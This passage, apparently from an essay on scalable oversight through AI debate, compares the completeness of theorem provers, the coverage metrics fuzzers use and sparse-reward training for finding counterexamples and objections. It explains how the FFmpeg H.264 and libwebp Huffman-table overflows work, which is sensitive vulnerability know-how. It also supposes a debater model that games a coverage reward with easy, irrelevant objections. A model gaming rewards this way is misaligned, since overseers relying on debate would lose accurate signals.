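No extension of this kind can cover every infinite countermodel. If a complete search for countermodels existed, it could run alongside a complete prover, and one of the two would always stop. Together they would decide every conjecture, which Church and Turing proved impossible.

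### Why working provers give up completeness

A fair search is slow because every new clause can combine with all the earlier ones. A thousand clauses make about half a million pairs. *Coming to Terms with Quantified Reasoning* (2016) points out that a prover that uses a naive fair search is not efficient, since the set of clauses grows at every step.

Users normally want an answer within a fixed time. Riazanov and Voronkov write in *Adaptive Saturation-Based Reasoning* (2001) that provers can do much better under such a limit with algorithms other than the ordinary complete ones. The prover Vampire uses their Limited Resource Strategy, which estimates which waiting clauses the prover will not reach before the deadline and deletes them. If the estimate is wrong, it may delete a clause the proof needs. Yet Bolan and colleagues note that Vampire can find some proofs with a time limit that is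 less than 5% of the time it needs without one. They attribute this partly to the deletions and partly to Vampire moving sooner through its schedule of strategies.

Deleting clauses cannot produce a false proof, because the remaining clauses still follow from the premises. But it makes a failed search less informative, because a contradiction may still exist when the prover runs out of steps. The same is true of strategies that are incomplete for other reasons. Logs from TPTP, a library of test problems for provers, show that Vampire may report "Refutation not found, incomplete strategy" when such a strategy ends without a proof.

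The developers of these tools chose speed over a guarantee they could have kept, which suggests that a guarantee without a time bound is of little use to someone with a deadline, such as a debater.

### The small-scope hypothesis

Daniel Jackson, who created the software design language Alloy, proposed another reason to trust a search that stops early. His small-scope hypothesis holds that most errors show up in some small case, so checking every case up to a small size should find most of them. Alloy users in the forum thread *Larger scope to make sure?* discuss limits of three to five objects of each kind, because the number of cases grows very quickly beyond that.

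Momtahan's *Towards A Small Model Theorem for Alloy* describes a theorem that gives a threshold size for certain formulas. If no counterexample exists at that size, none exists at all. For example, suppose a claim about people uses only three yes-or-no properties, such as having a key, and no relations between people. Two people who agree on all three properties are interchangeable, so any counterexample still works after removing all but one person of each type, which leaves at most 2³ = 8 people. This argument doesn't apply to the rule about bosses in the earlier example, because that rule relates one person to another.

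The Equational Theories Project provides unusually good evidence for the hypothesis, because its participants know which implications are false. Tables with at most four elements refuted over 96% of the false implications, in 165 hours of processor time. Covering five-element tables as well would have meant checking about 3 × 10¹⁷ more. However, the project's equations are short, and longer ones may need larger counterexamples.

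Evidence from software is harder to interpret. Pamela Zave used Alloy to check small cases of Chord, a respected protocol designed by experts at MIT, and found serious bugs. Small cases can therefore expose errors that experts overlooked, but we can't infer from these bugs how many others appear only in larger cases.

An error in DynamoDB, a database that Amazon launched in 2012, shows that "small" can mean different things. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe et al., 2015) reports that a DynamoDB engineer had tested the database with simulated network failures, run long stress tests and written informal proofs. The engineer then described the design in the specification language TLA+ and ran a model checker, a program that explores every sequence of events the design allows. The checker found that a particular sequence of failures and recovery steps, interleaved with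 other processing, could lose data. The shortest such sequence had 35 steps.

A search limited to 34 steps would have found nothing. If five different events were possible at each step, there would be about 3 × 10²⁴ sequences of length 35. A model checker can still search them because many sequences lead to the same state, which it needs to explore only once. It also works on a version of the design with a fixed number of parts, and that version was large enough to contain the error.

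Rare sequences still matter at Amazon's scale. Newcombe and colleagues report that S3, Amazon's storage service, handled 1.1 million requests per second. At that rate, an event that occurs once in a trillion requests would happen about every ten days.

### Two conjectures that survived long searches

In 1919 George Pólya asked whether, for every x from 2 upwards, at least half of the whole numbers up to x have an odd number of prime factors. Repeated factors count, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. Humphries (2011), in *The Distribution of Weighted Sums of the Liouville Function and Pólya's Conjecture*, recounts that Haselgrove announced a disproof in 1958 and that Tanaka later identified the first failure, at x = 906,150,257. Checking each x in order would therefore find no exception in the first 900 million cases.

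The conjecture fails for most values from there to 906,488,079, a window that contains about one in 3,000 of the numbers below a billion. Random draws below a billion would therefore reach the window in far fewer steps than counting up from 1, although each draw takes much more work than one step of the count. Mathematicians had reason to doubt the conjecture before anyone found a counterexample, because Ingham had shown that it would imply an unlikely relation among the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of primes.

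The Mertens conjecture of 1897 survived even longer. It concerns a running total over the whole numbers from 1 to x. The total rises by 1 for each product of an even number of different primes (including 1, which counts as a product of no primes), falls by 1 for each product of an odd number of different primes, and stays the same for numbers with a repeated prime factor. The conjecture states that for every x above 1 the total stays strictly between −√x and √x. *A round of Pintz to celebrate oscillations in sums* (2025) reports that this holds for all computed values, which go up to 10¹⁶.

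Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele nevertheless disproved the Mertens conjecture in 1985, without finding a specific x for which it fails. Kim and Nguyen (2025) explain how in *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture*. If the conjecture were true, the total divided by √x would be very close to a sum of infinitely many waves, each with a known frequency and height. Where the peaks of enough waves nearly coincide, the sum exceeds 1, which contradicts the conjecture. Odlyzko and te Riele found such a place with an algorithm for lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

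Kim and Nguyen improved the search and proved that the first counterexample lies below e raised to the power 1.96 × 10¹⁹, a number with about 8.5 × 10¹⁸ digits. The first counterexample may be much smaller, but nobody has a practical way to find it. Trying every x in order is a complete search for a counterexample, but it would have been useless here. A proof refuted the conjecture, so a debater who looked only for concrete counterexamples would have lost to anyone defending it.

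### What completeness could mean for debate

Debates have length limits, so the number of possible objections is finite. A debater with a copy of the judge could in principle try them all, so the search would be guaranteed to end. But it would be infeasible, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ objections of just 20 words.

A language model samples its objections instead of listing them. If the right objection has probability p on each independent attempt, the model will produce it eventually, after 1/p attempts on average. This is a form of completeness, but it gives no useful time bound unless somebody knows that p is not tiny.

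Training can remove even this guarantee, because it changes p. Suppose an objection has a 1% chance of appearing in the first training debate, and each debate without it lowers that chance by a tenth of its current value. Even over an unlimited number of debates, the debater has at most a 1% ÷ 0.1 = 10% chance of ever producing the objection. This search is unfair in the provers' sense. Developers could use the provers' remedy by reserving a fixed share of debates for objections sampled from the model as it was before training. With one debate in ten reserved, this objection would appear about once in 1,000 debates.

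The rules of a debate can also reduce how much Bob has to search. If Alice claims that a conclusion follows from some premises, the judge can require her to write out the derivation. Bob then only has to check a finite list of steps, and any mistake is in one of them. But a full derivation may be too long for a debate. If Alice gives only an outline, Bob has to find the gap himself, and the completeness theorems put no limit on how long that will take.

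## What coverage measures and what it misses

When a search stops early without finding a failure, somebody has to judge how thorough it was. The lack of failures isn't enough to go on, because a fuzzer that doesn't work at all also finds no bugs, as Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) point out in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*. Testers therefore usually look at coverage, the share of the program that the search has visited. They can count it in several ways, and a program can have 100% coverage by one of them and still crash.

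### Four kinds of coverage on one program

The following function calculates how many frames, or fixed-size pieces, a server needs to send a message.

```
function frame_count(length, padding, clear, refill):
    room = 4312
    if clear:
        room = 0
    if refill:
        room = 4312
    return length / (room - padding)
```

Here `room` is the size of a frame in bytes, `padding` is the number of those bytes that hold filler, and `clear` and `refill` are on/off settings. The function divides by zero and crashes whenever `room` equals `padding`.

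Line coverage is the share of lines that ran at least once. A single test with both settings on and no padding returns a normal result and runs every line, so line coverage is already 100%.

Edge coverage counts the jumps between blocks of code, called edges. The first test never skipped the code under either `if`. A second test with both settings off skips both, so the two tests together cover every edge. According to GitHub, the most common fuzzers track edges by default.

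Neither test crashes, but the function does crash with `clear` on, `refill` off and no padding, because `room` is still 0 at the division. The two tests cover every jump on that route, but never in that combination. Context-sensitive coverage records each jump together with the code that ran just before it, so it would count this route as unexplored. The drawback is the number of combinations, since a function with 20 such settings in a row has more than a million routes, even though two tests can cover all 60 of its edges. GitHub's guide recommends more than 90% ordinary code coverage, but describes anything above 60% as very good for context-sensitive coverage.

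Value coverage records which values a variable has taken. With both settings off, the function also crashes if `padding` is 4,312, and no number of runs with other values on the same route will reveal this. The number comes from GitHub's example of a web server. A fuzzer had run one of the server's functions 1,910 times without a failure, but the function divides by zero when a field the visitor controls equals 4,312. If the fuzzer had drawn that field evenly from all 32-bit numbers, its chance of hitting 4,312 in 1,910 runs would have been about one in 2.2 million.

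Nobody can try all 4.3 billion values of every variable, so testers group values into buckets and count a bucket as covered once any value in it has occurred. If each bucket holds a thousand values, a run with 4,500 covers the bucket that contains 4,312, so value coverage can reach 100% without triggering the crash. Smaller buckets help, but they take more computing resources. GitHub advises using value coverage only for variables that the input controls and that feed into critical operations, so the tester has to guess which variables those are.

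### Code that never ran and code that ran without failing

In December 2024, a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, which handles audio and video on many Linux desktops and had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years. GStreamer had only two active fuzzers, compared with 139 for OpenSSL, and they executed about 19% of its code. Testing the other 81% mainly required new harnesses.

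Fuzzers cover 93% of the lines in bzip2, a compression library. That leaves little code where a bug could be missed because no fuzzer ran it, but coverage doesn't measure how many of the covered lines would fail on some other input.

The coverage percentage can also fall because developers add code, even when the fuzzers execute about as many lines as before. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in the cryptography library mbedtls, whose coverage fell steadily over 2,247 reports.

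A flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many video services and players rely on, shows how long a bug can survive in covered code. The flaw was there while Google fuzzed FFmpeg continuously for more than two years, eventually on 2,000 processor cores and with sample files that improved coverage (Google, 2014). Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, found the flaw in 2026 (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*).

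The flaw is in the decoder for H.264, a common video format. H.264 divides each frame into blocks of 16 × 16 pixels and groups the blocks into slices. To smooth the picture, the decoder sometimes needs the pixels of a neighbouring block, but only if that block is in the same slice. FFmpeg therefore keeps a table with the slice number of every block. It goes wrong as follows:

1. Each entry in the table has 16 bits, so it can hold numbers from 0 to 65,535. The counter that numbers the slices has 32 bits and no upper limit.
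2. Before decoding, FFmpeg fills the table with 65,535 as a marker that means "no slice here yet".
3. An attacker builds a frame with 65,536 slices. Numbering starts at 0, so the last slice is number 65,535.
4. A block in that slice checks whether its left-hand neighbour belongs to the same slice. There is no neighbour, and the table contains the marker, 65,535.
5. The two numbers match, so the decoder treats the missing block as real, writes outside its memory and crashes.

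Ordinary video has only a handful of slices per frame. If every slice covers a different part of the picture, a frame with 65,536 of them needs at least 4,096 × 4,096 pixels, about twice as many as a 4K frame. The faulty use of the marker dates from 2003, and a 2010 rewrite made it exploitable. Carlini and colleagues don't consider it critical, because an attacker can write only a few bytes and would struggle to build a working attack from that.

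According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated tools had hit the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. Edge coverage would not have helped, because ordinary video often has neighbours both in the same slice and in different ones, so both outcomes of the comparison occur all the time. Value coverage of the slice counter would have shown that only small numbers had occurred, but somebody would first have had to pick that variable out of the thousands in FFmpeg.

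### Whether coverage predicts how many bugs a search finds

These cases show that covered code can contain bugs, but high coverage could still be a good sign on average. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) tested this in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*. They took five Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines and drew 31,000 random subsets of the developers' own tests, each with 3 to 3,000 tests. To measure how well each subset detected faults, they made thousands of altered copies of each program, called mutants, each with one small change such as a reversed condition, and counted how many mutants made at least one test in the subset fail.

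Subsets with higher line coverage detected more mutants. The correlation was between 0.81 and 0.95, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the subset with higher coverage always detected more. But larger subsets have higher coverage and detect more mutants. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only subsets of the same size, the correlation for the date library Joda Time fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, which reads Microsoft Office files, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted mutant detection no better than line coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding poorly tested code but is a bad target for quality.

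Holmes later co-wrote *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which rejects this method. The paper argues that because developers raise coverage by adding tests, holding test set size fixed necessarily weakens the correlation between coverage and bug detection. The researchers instead built test sets for 231 real bugs one test at a time, keeping a test only if it raised coverage. These sets were more likely to detect the bug than random sets of the same size. Coverage is therefore useful for choosing the next test, but this doesn't show that a program with high coverage has few bugs left.

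Böhme and colleagues ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs, with 20 campaigns of 23 hours for each pair of fuzzer and program. After they removed duplicates from 341,595 bug reports, 235 distinct bugs remained. Coverage and the number of bugs found had an average correlation of 0.91. However, both totals can only rise during a campaign, so much of this correlation would appear even if new coverage had little to do with finding bugs. The fuzzers reached most of the branches they covered in the first 15 minutes of the 23 hours.

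The researchers also ranked the ten fuzzers by coverage and by bugs found. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.50, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When two fuzzers differed significantly on both measures, the one with higher coverage found fewer bugs on roughly 10% to 20% of the programs.

Part of this disagreement may come from noise in the bug counts. *In Bugs We Trust?* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reused the data and repeatedly split the programs into random halves. The rankings by bugs on the two halves agreed at only 0.37, because bugs are rare and a few lucky finds can change the order. The ranking by coverage on one half predicted the ranking by bugs on the other half better, at 0.63. On Magma, a test suite with 138 known bugs inserted by researchers, both figures were about 0.6. Coverage is thus a reasonable way to compare fuzzers when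 bugs are scarce. But the best of ten fuzzers may miss most of the bugs in a program, and neither study measures that.

The coverage figures themselves may also be unreliable. Böhme and colleagues ran their experiments on FuzzBench, Google's platform for comparing fuzzers. Holl, Weiß and Borgolte found problems at every stage of FuzzBench's coverage analysis that could affect the results.

Shirai and colleagues studied how coverage changed when OSS-Fuzz found bugs. They compared coverage before and after each of about 1.12 million short fuzzing sessions from 878 projects.

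| Change in coverage | Sessions that found a bug | Sessions that found none |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | 51.6% | 20.6% |
| Stayed the same | 20.5% | 61.0% |
| Fell | 27.9% | 18.4% |

Sessions that found a bug were more likely than others to show a rise in coverage, and also more likely to show a fall. Shirai and colleagues think the falls happened when developers had just made large changes to the code. Such changes also introduce new bugs, so they could also explain some of the link between rising coverage and bugs. A fifth of the sessions that found a bug had no change in coverage, so a tester who had stopped once coverage levelled off would have missed those bugs.

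### Mutation testing

The mutants in the 2014 study also provide an alternative to coverage. Mutation testing scores a test suite by the share of planted changes it detects, so a line counts only if some test fails when that line is wrong.

In the example program, suppose a mutant replaces the minus sign in the last line with a plus. The two tests that covered every edge both had a padding of 0, and adding 0 gives the same result as subtracting it. Neither test can detect the mutant, which shows that no test has used any padding. A test with a padding of 100 would detect it, provided that the test checks the answer as well as checking for a crash. The bug at 4,312 would remain, but the tests would at least exercise the right variable.

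Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can detect them. Inozemtseva and Holmes give the example of a loop that counts up from 0 and stops when the counter equals 10. A mutant that stops when the counter is at least 10 does the same thing. No program can identify all such mutants, and checking thousands by hand takes too long, so they assumed that every mutant the developers' full set of tests had missed behaved like the original. For Apache POI, they excluded 35% of the mutants this way, including any that were real faults. Their scores therefore don't measure what the full set of tests missed.

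Mutation scores do seem to capture more than coverage. Chen and colleagues shrank sets of tests that had detected a real bug. The smaller sets often missed the bug if they only had to keep the same coverage. Most still detected it if they had to detect the same mutants, though these sets were also larger. The best strategy was to add tests for coverage first and then for the remaining mutants. But a mutant usually changes just one symbol, and Böhme and colleagues caution that mutants may not represent real bugs. FFmpeg's flaw, for instance, depended on a marker in one place and a counter with no limit in another.

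### Neuron coverage

Researchers have already tried to adapt coverage to neural networks. Line coverage is useless there because a network runs the same code on almost every input and only the numbers change. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao, Yang and Jana, 2017) proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. It generated inputs that both raised this share and made several networks give conflicting outputs.

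In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues took algorithms that alter images to make a network misclassify them, and added a reward for activating more neurons. Higher neuron coverage led to fewer errors found, less natural images and a stronger bias towards certain wrong answers.

Part of the problem is that neuron coverage is easy to satisfy. If one image activates half of 100 neurons and a second activates the other half, two tests reach 100% coverage, although there are about 10³⁰ possible patterns of active and inactive neurons. Later researchers changed what they measured. In 2023, for example, Yuan, Pang and Wang proposed a measure based on how the outputs of a whole layer are distributed.

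A fuzzer can't trigger a bug in a line it never runs, so low line coverage always means that part of the search is missing. Low neuron coverage doesn't always mean this, because the network may need an inactive neuron only for inputs that nobody cares about. The network can also give a wrong answer using neurons that earlier tests activated many times. Any coverage measure for debate needs a link, like the one line coverage has, between what the search has left out and what it could have missed.

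### Measures for a debate

Suppose Alice claims that a patient is more likely to survive at North hospital than at South hospital. The full records are below, and the patients do not differ in any other relevant way.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 810 of 900 survived (90%) | 95 of 100 survived (95%) |
| Severe cases | 30 of 100 survived (30%) | 360 of 900 survived (40%) |
| All cases | 840 of 1,000 survived (84%) | 455 of 1,000 survived (45.5%) |

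South has a higher survival rate than North for both mild and severe cases, but a lower rate overall because it treats far more severe cases. Alice's argument has three steps, the last of which is false: 840 of North's 1,000 patients survived, 455 of South's 1,000 did, and therefore a patient's chances are better at North.

The simplest measure for a debate is the share of Alice's steps that Bob has challenged, which resembles line coverage. Bob asks for North's records, then for South's, and then asks whether the gap could be due to chance. Alice answers all three correctly. Bob has challenged every step, but he misses the lie because he never asked how ill the patients were. Alice's argument assumes that both hospitals treat similar patients, but that assumption isn't one of the written steps. Line coverage similarly misses a necessary check that a programmer forgot to write, because it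 counts only lines that exist. The problem is worse in a debate because Alice chooses what to write down and can leave out the weakest part on purpose.

Low coverage of steps is still informative. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, an error is equally likely to be in any of them, and Bob can expose it only by challenging that step. If he challenges 19 steps, he misses at least 81% of errors. By the formula given earlier for a fruitless search, a claim that had a 50% chance of being false still has at least a 45% chance. If he challenges 93 steps, the chance could be anywhere from 7%, if he always asks the right question, to 50%, if he always asks the wrong one.

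A judge could instead keep a checklist of objection types, such as wrong data, chance, a biased source and a difference between the groups, and measure how many Bob has tried. This would push Bob towards the question he missed. But he might ask whether South's patients were older, which counts as a difference between the groups. Alice shows that the ages match, and the judge ticks off the type. Bob has now tried everything on the list without mentioning severity. The same thing happened in the example program when a padding of 4,500 covered the bucket that contained 4,312.

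The third measure is semantic spread. A language model can convert each objection into a list of numbers, so that objections with similar meanings get similar numbers. Developers could divide the space of possible meanings into regions and count how many contain at least one of Bob's objections. "South's patients were older" and "South's patients were sicker" could easily fall into the same region, which would then count as covered even if Bob raised only the first. Smaller regions would separate them, but dividing just 20 of the numbers into ten ranges each produces 10²⁰ regions. Most of those would contain no sensible objection to Alice's claim, so developers would learn little about what Bob has missed from an empty region, just as they learn little from an inactive neuron.

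Using any of these measures as a reward in training could also teach a debater with limited turns to use its turns on easy objections, whether or not they matter. An objection about the hospital's car park covers a new region just as an objection about severity does, and it is easier to think of.

Mutation testing has a more direct counterpart. Developers could take arguments known to be sound, plant an error in each, and count how often Bob finds it. This would measure his miss rate only for the kinds of errors they plant. If they only altered survival figures, Bob could get a perfect score by checking the records and still lose to Alice, whose figures are all correct.

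## How feedback guides a search, and where it gives none

Coverage is an unreliable measure of what a search has missed, but it is very useful for deciding where to look next. In the earlier program that crashes on "bad!", feedback on each byte cut the search from billions of tries to about a thousand.

That figure assumes that the fuzzer knows which byte to change. Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury, in *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain*, work through the same example for a fuzzer that picks one of the four positions at random. It needs 4 × 256 tries for each byte and 4,096 in total. By the same reasoning, a trigger of k bytes takes 256ᵏ tries without feedback and 256k² with it, or 1.8 × 10¹⁹ and 16,384 for eight bytes.

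Feedback helps less when a fuzzer has to get more bytes right before receiving any. If the program checked two bytes at a time, each pair would take up to 65,536 tries, even for a fuzzer that knew which pair to change. The difficulty of a search therefore depends mostly on its longest stretch without feedback.

### Spending effort on rare behaviour

A fuzzer may have thousands of stored inputs and must choose which one to mutate next. According to AFL++'s *Technical Details*, new inputs added to the queue don't automatically replace older ones, so the search can explore features of a file format that never occur together. But most mutated inputs still follow the same few paths through the code. Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury ran AFL for ten minutes on nm, a tool that lists the names in a compiled program. About 10% of the paths had each received between 1,000 and 100,000 inputs, while 30% had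 received just one. The busy paths are often those that reject invalid files, and a mutated invalid file is nearly always invalid too.

Their modified fuzzer, AFLFast, divides its effort differently:

1. It tries only a few mutations of a newly stored input.
2. Each time it returns to that input, it doubles the number, up to a limit.
3. It divides the number by how many inputs have already taken the same path.

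In the "bad!" example, a fuzzer that always makes 65,536 mutations of each stored input needs about 262,000 tries, while an AFLFast-type schedule needs about 4,096. On a set of standard Unix programming tools, AFLFast exposed six vulnerabilities up to 14 times faster than AFL, and three others that AFL missed in eight 24-hour runs. Böhme and colleagues expect AFL to find those three with more time. AFLFast uses the same mutations as AFL, so it can't reach anything that AFL could never reach.

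Entropic, a later scheduler, favours stored inputs whose mutations produce varied behaviour. Böhme, Manès and Cha (2023), in *Boosting Fuzzer Efficiency*, measure this variety by entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of mutations that produce behaviour i. Two behaviours that occur equally often give an entropy of 0.69. If one occurs three times as often as the other, the entropy is 0.56, because the next mutation will probably show nothing new.

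At first, this formula gave an estimated entropy of zero to any input the fuzzer had never mutated, because that input had shown no variety, so the fuzzer would never have chosen it. The researchers fixed this by assuming at the start that all known behaviours are equally likely. They also counted only rare behaviours, because the common ones made all the estimates similar. In six-hour runs on 263 programs, Entropic covered more code than libFuzzer's old schedule on about 77% of them, and reached the old schedule's final coverage in half the time or less on about 50%. Entropic is now libFuzzer's default.

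Rewarding variety can also mislead a search. *Greybox fuzzing time-intensive programs* (2023) tested several schedules on small artificial programs in which the fuzzer had to guess correct input values one after another. Choosing mutants only because they differed from earlier ones made the search worse by leading it away from inputs that were almost right. In the "bad!" program, "bad?" is a much better starting point than "zebra", even though "zebra" is less similar to the inputs in the queue.

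### Getting past a comparison

Many file formats begin with a fixed sequence of bytes, and programs often check the whole sequence in one comparison. If the sequence is eight bytes long, an input with seven correct bytes then gives the fuzzer the same feedback as an input with none. Fuzzers have several ways around this.

Comparison splitting rewrites the program so that it checks one byte at a time. This turns an eight-byte comparison into eight steps, each with its own feedback. AFL++'s *README.laf-intel.md* credits the idea to a developer who uses the name laf-intel. The technique requires the program's source code and is off by default in AFL++.

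Another method is to copy the expected value from the running program. *REDQUEEN* (Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that expects a file to start with "MAGICHDR". The fuzzer runs it on "TestSeedInput" and records that the program compared "TestSeed" with "MAGICHDR". It then replaces "TestSeed" in the input with "MAGICHDR" and runs the program again, so it passes the check in two runs instead of the roughly 10¹⁹ that random guessing would take.

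REDQUEEN found all but two of the 2,265 listed bugs in LAVA-M, a test suite of planted bugs, and 335 unlisted ones. An input triggers these bugs only if it passes comparisons with fixed values, so the suite suits REDQUEEN's copying method. Copying works when the compared value appears almost unchanged in the input, and Aschermann and colleagues found that this is common in real programs.

A fuzzer can sometimes get past a comparison by finding one of the compared values in the input and replacing it with the other. This fails if the program first does arithmetic on the input. Suppose a bug appears only when 3x + 7 = 1,000. With x = 5, the program compares 22 with 1,000, but the input contains no 22 to replace. Symbolic execution handles this case by treating x as an unknown, collecting the conditions along a path through the program and passing them to a constraint solver, which returns x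 = 331.

The drawback is again the number of paths, which doubles with each independent yes-or-no choice. Concolic execution reduces the work by following one real run and using the solver to find an input that changes a single choice along it. Both methods still spend much more time on each input than an ordinary fuzzer does. Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury note that fuzzers with no program analysis can produce several orders of magnitude more tests in the same time, which is why these simple tools still find most vulnerabilities.

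### Choosing the next clause in a proof

Theorem provers must also choose where to look next. A prover of the kind described earlier picks one waiting clause, combines it with the clauses it has already processed, and adds the results to the queue. Schulz and Möhrmann point out in *Performance of Clause Selection Heuristics for Saturation-Based Theorem Proving* that the search space is infinite and proofs in it are rare.

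In the example about Mia's boss, the prover derives two new clauses from "Mia's boss has a key". One states that Mia's boss is on the register, and the other that the boss of Mia's boss has a key. A prover that prefers short clauses picks the first, which immediately completes the refutation. But the same preference delays a proof that depends on a long intermediate clause.

A fuzzer that reaches the third character check in the "bad!" program has definitely made progress. A prover can't be sure of progress until it reaches the empty clause, because even a short clause may be a dead end. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to predict which clauses are useful. In *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement*, Suda (2025) calls clause selection "arguably the most important choice point" in this kind of proving. He trained a network on successful proofs by the prover Vampire.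 On problems outside the training set, and under a short limit on computation, Vampire solved 20% more with the network choosing clauses than with the strategy from which the network first learned.

*Teaching Vampire New Tricks* (2026) describes a training loop in which Vampire attempts a set of problems, a network trains on records of the successful attempts, and the two steps repeat until performance stops improving. An untrained network chooses clauses more or less at random, so Vampire's built-in rules guide the first round. A problem that Vampire can't solve adds nothing to the training data, so the network can later solve it only if what it learned from easier proofs carries over.

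### The libwebp bug

In September 2023, Apple reported a flaw in libwebp, Google's library for WebP images. Attackers were already using the flaw, and Google soon released an urgent fix for Chrome. In Isosceles' *The WebP 0day*, Ben Hawkes writes that it was probably the same flaw that the research group Citizen Lab had just found in an attack on an iPhone with NSO Group's Pegasus spyware.

None of the obstacles described earlier explains why fuzzing missed the bug. OSS-Fuzz had tested the relevant code extensively. SRLabs found that two of libwebp's seven harnesses crashed when given a file that triggers the bug, and AddressSanitizer reported the error, so the fuzzers would have found the bug if they had produced such a file for either harness.

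The bug is in the code for lossless images, which uses Huffman coding. This method gives common values short codes and rare values long ones. To read the codes quickly, libwebp builds five lookup tables and stores them one after another in a single block of memory. Google had calculated the largest size that a valid table of each kind can have and made the block exactly big enough for all five:

654 + 630 + 630 + 630 + 410 = 2,954 entries.

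This was unsafe because libwebp wrote each table's entries before checking whether the code was valid. An invalid fifth table could therefore take up more than 410 entries before the check rejected it. In the file that SRLabs analysed, the fifth table takes up 414.

Four extra entries cause an overflow only if the first four tables leave almost no free space. An attacker has to make all four as large as possible while keeping them valid, and then add an invalid fifth table with a specific shape. To get one table of 630 entries, for example, the file gives ten-bit codes to 241 of the 256 values, nine-bit codes to seven, and codes of other specific lengths to the remaining eight. If a single bit is wrong, libwebp reports a damaged image and stops.

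Coverage barely changes as the table grows, because larger tables run the same code with more repetitions. AFL records how often each jump occurs, but as Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury explain, it groups the counts so that a difference usually registers only when the count roughly doubles. It treats a loop that runs 600 times the same as one that runs 630 times, so the larger table alone doesn't cause AFL to keep the input.

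The lead developer of AFL++ tested whether his fuzzer could find the bug, and published the results with SRLabs. He started from five ordinary images and ran copies of AFL++ with different settings, which between them used context-sensitive coverage, comparison splitting, comparison copying and AddressSanitizer. To save time, he limited the coverage feedback to functions he had identified on the route to the crash.

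Three days of fuzzing produced no crash. He then added an input in which two thirds of the required tables were already in place, and AFL++ found the bug after about 40 hours. An earlier version of the article reported that AFL++ found the bug starting from ordinary images, but a partly corrupted file had got into the starting inputs by mistake.

The published list of functions that gave feedback leaves out `BuildHuffmanTable`, where the overflow happens, so this setup may have been worse at finding the bug than an ordinary one. But OSS-Fuzz, which had no such restriction, also missed it. After the fix, Google wrote a new fuzzer specifically for the Huffman code, and that missed the bug too, although Hawkes ran it only briefly.

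SRLabs estimates that AFL++ would have had to guess about 20 bytes without any help. Those bytes have 256²⁰, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸, possible settings. A million processor cores, each running 10,000 inputs per second, would need about 5 × 10³⁰ years to try them all. Hawkes found that many different files trigger the overflow, but even if 10²⁴ of the settings worked, the same cores would need about five million years on average to find one. If each correct byte had produced its own feedback, the formula above gives 256 × 20² = 102,400 tries, which one core could complete in about ten seconds.

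Hawkes thought newer tools based on symbolic execution might find the bug. SRLabs disagrees and suggests only a formal proof of memory safety would have revealed it, but its experiment did not include a concolic tool. Hawkes suspects that the people who first found the bug read the code, noticed that it didn't check the block's size when writing to it, and worked out how to exceed that size. He took about three working days to build a file that triggered the bug, with help from another researcher and the fix to show him where to look. He used a program that calculates the largest valid tables, so he could fill the block deliberately instead of guessing its contents.

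### Training a language model with sparse rewards

A language model that learns to find counterexamples has a similar problem. If all its attempts on a hard problem fail, it receives no reward and learns nothing from them. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the sparse reward problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Disprove*, tried to solve it by adding a reward for partial success.

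They began with theorems that already had proofs in Lean and removed one condition from each. For example, the theorem "if n is prime and greater than 2, then n is odd" becomes false without the condition that n is prime, and 4 is a counterexample. This produced 575,039 candidate problems from 321,929 theorems. Some have no counterexample because the statement remains true without the missing condition. For instance, "if n is divisible by 4 and by 6, then n is even" stays true if either condition is removed.

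One model proposed a counterexample, and a second wrote a proof that Lean could check. The main reward required a proof that the counterexample met the remaining conditions and violated the conclusion. The additional reward required a proof that it violated the removed condition. Every real counterexample must do this, since otherwise the original theorem would apply to it. In the example, proposing 4 earns both rewards. Proposing 9 earns only the additional reward, because 9 isn't prime but is odd, and proposing 7 earns neither.

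The researchers trained models with and without the second reward and compared them on 3,000 held-out problems. The second reward raised the success rate modestly, from about 43% to 49% with one attempt per problem and from 47% to 54% with nine. Some of the 46% that the models trained with both rewards left unsolved after nine attempts may have no counterexample, so the true miss rate is unknown.

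Li and colleagues also tested the full system on three benchmarks. For-Counter contains 1,058 statements from textbooks of counterexamples. The other two contain 3,000 problems each, based on faulty steps in proofs and faulty translations of theorems into Lean.

| Problems solved | Best other model, one attempt | New system, one attempt | Best other model, nine attempts | New system, nine attempts |
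|---|---|---|---|---|
| For-Counter | 127 | 222 | 224 | 302 |
| Faulty proof steps | 144 | 213 | 234 | 295 |
| Faulty translations | 111 | 174 | 249 | 313 |

These gains combine the effects of the new training problems, the division into two models and the second reward. The researchers also replaced each trained model in turn with its untrained version. On For-Counter, training only the model that proposes counterexamples raised the single-attempt success rate from 14.1% to 15.2%. Training only the model that writes the proofs raised it to 19.1%, and training both raised it to 20.9%. Most of the improvement therefore came from better proofs.

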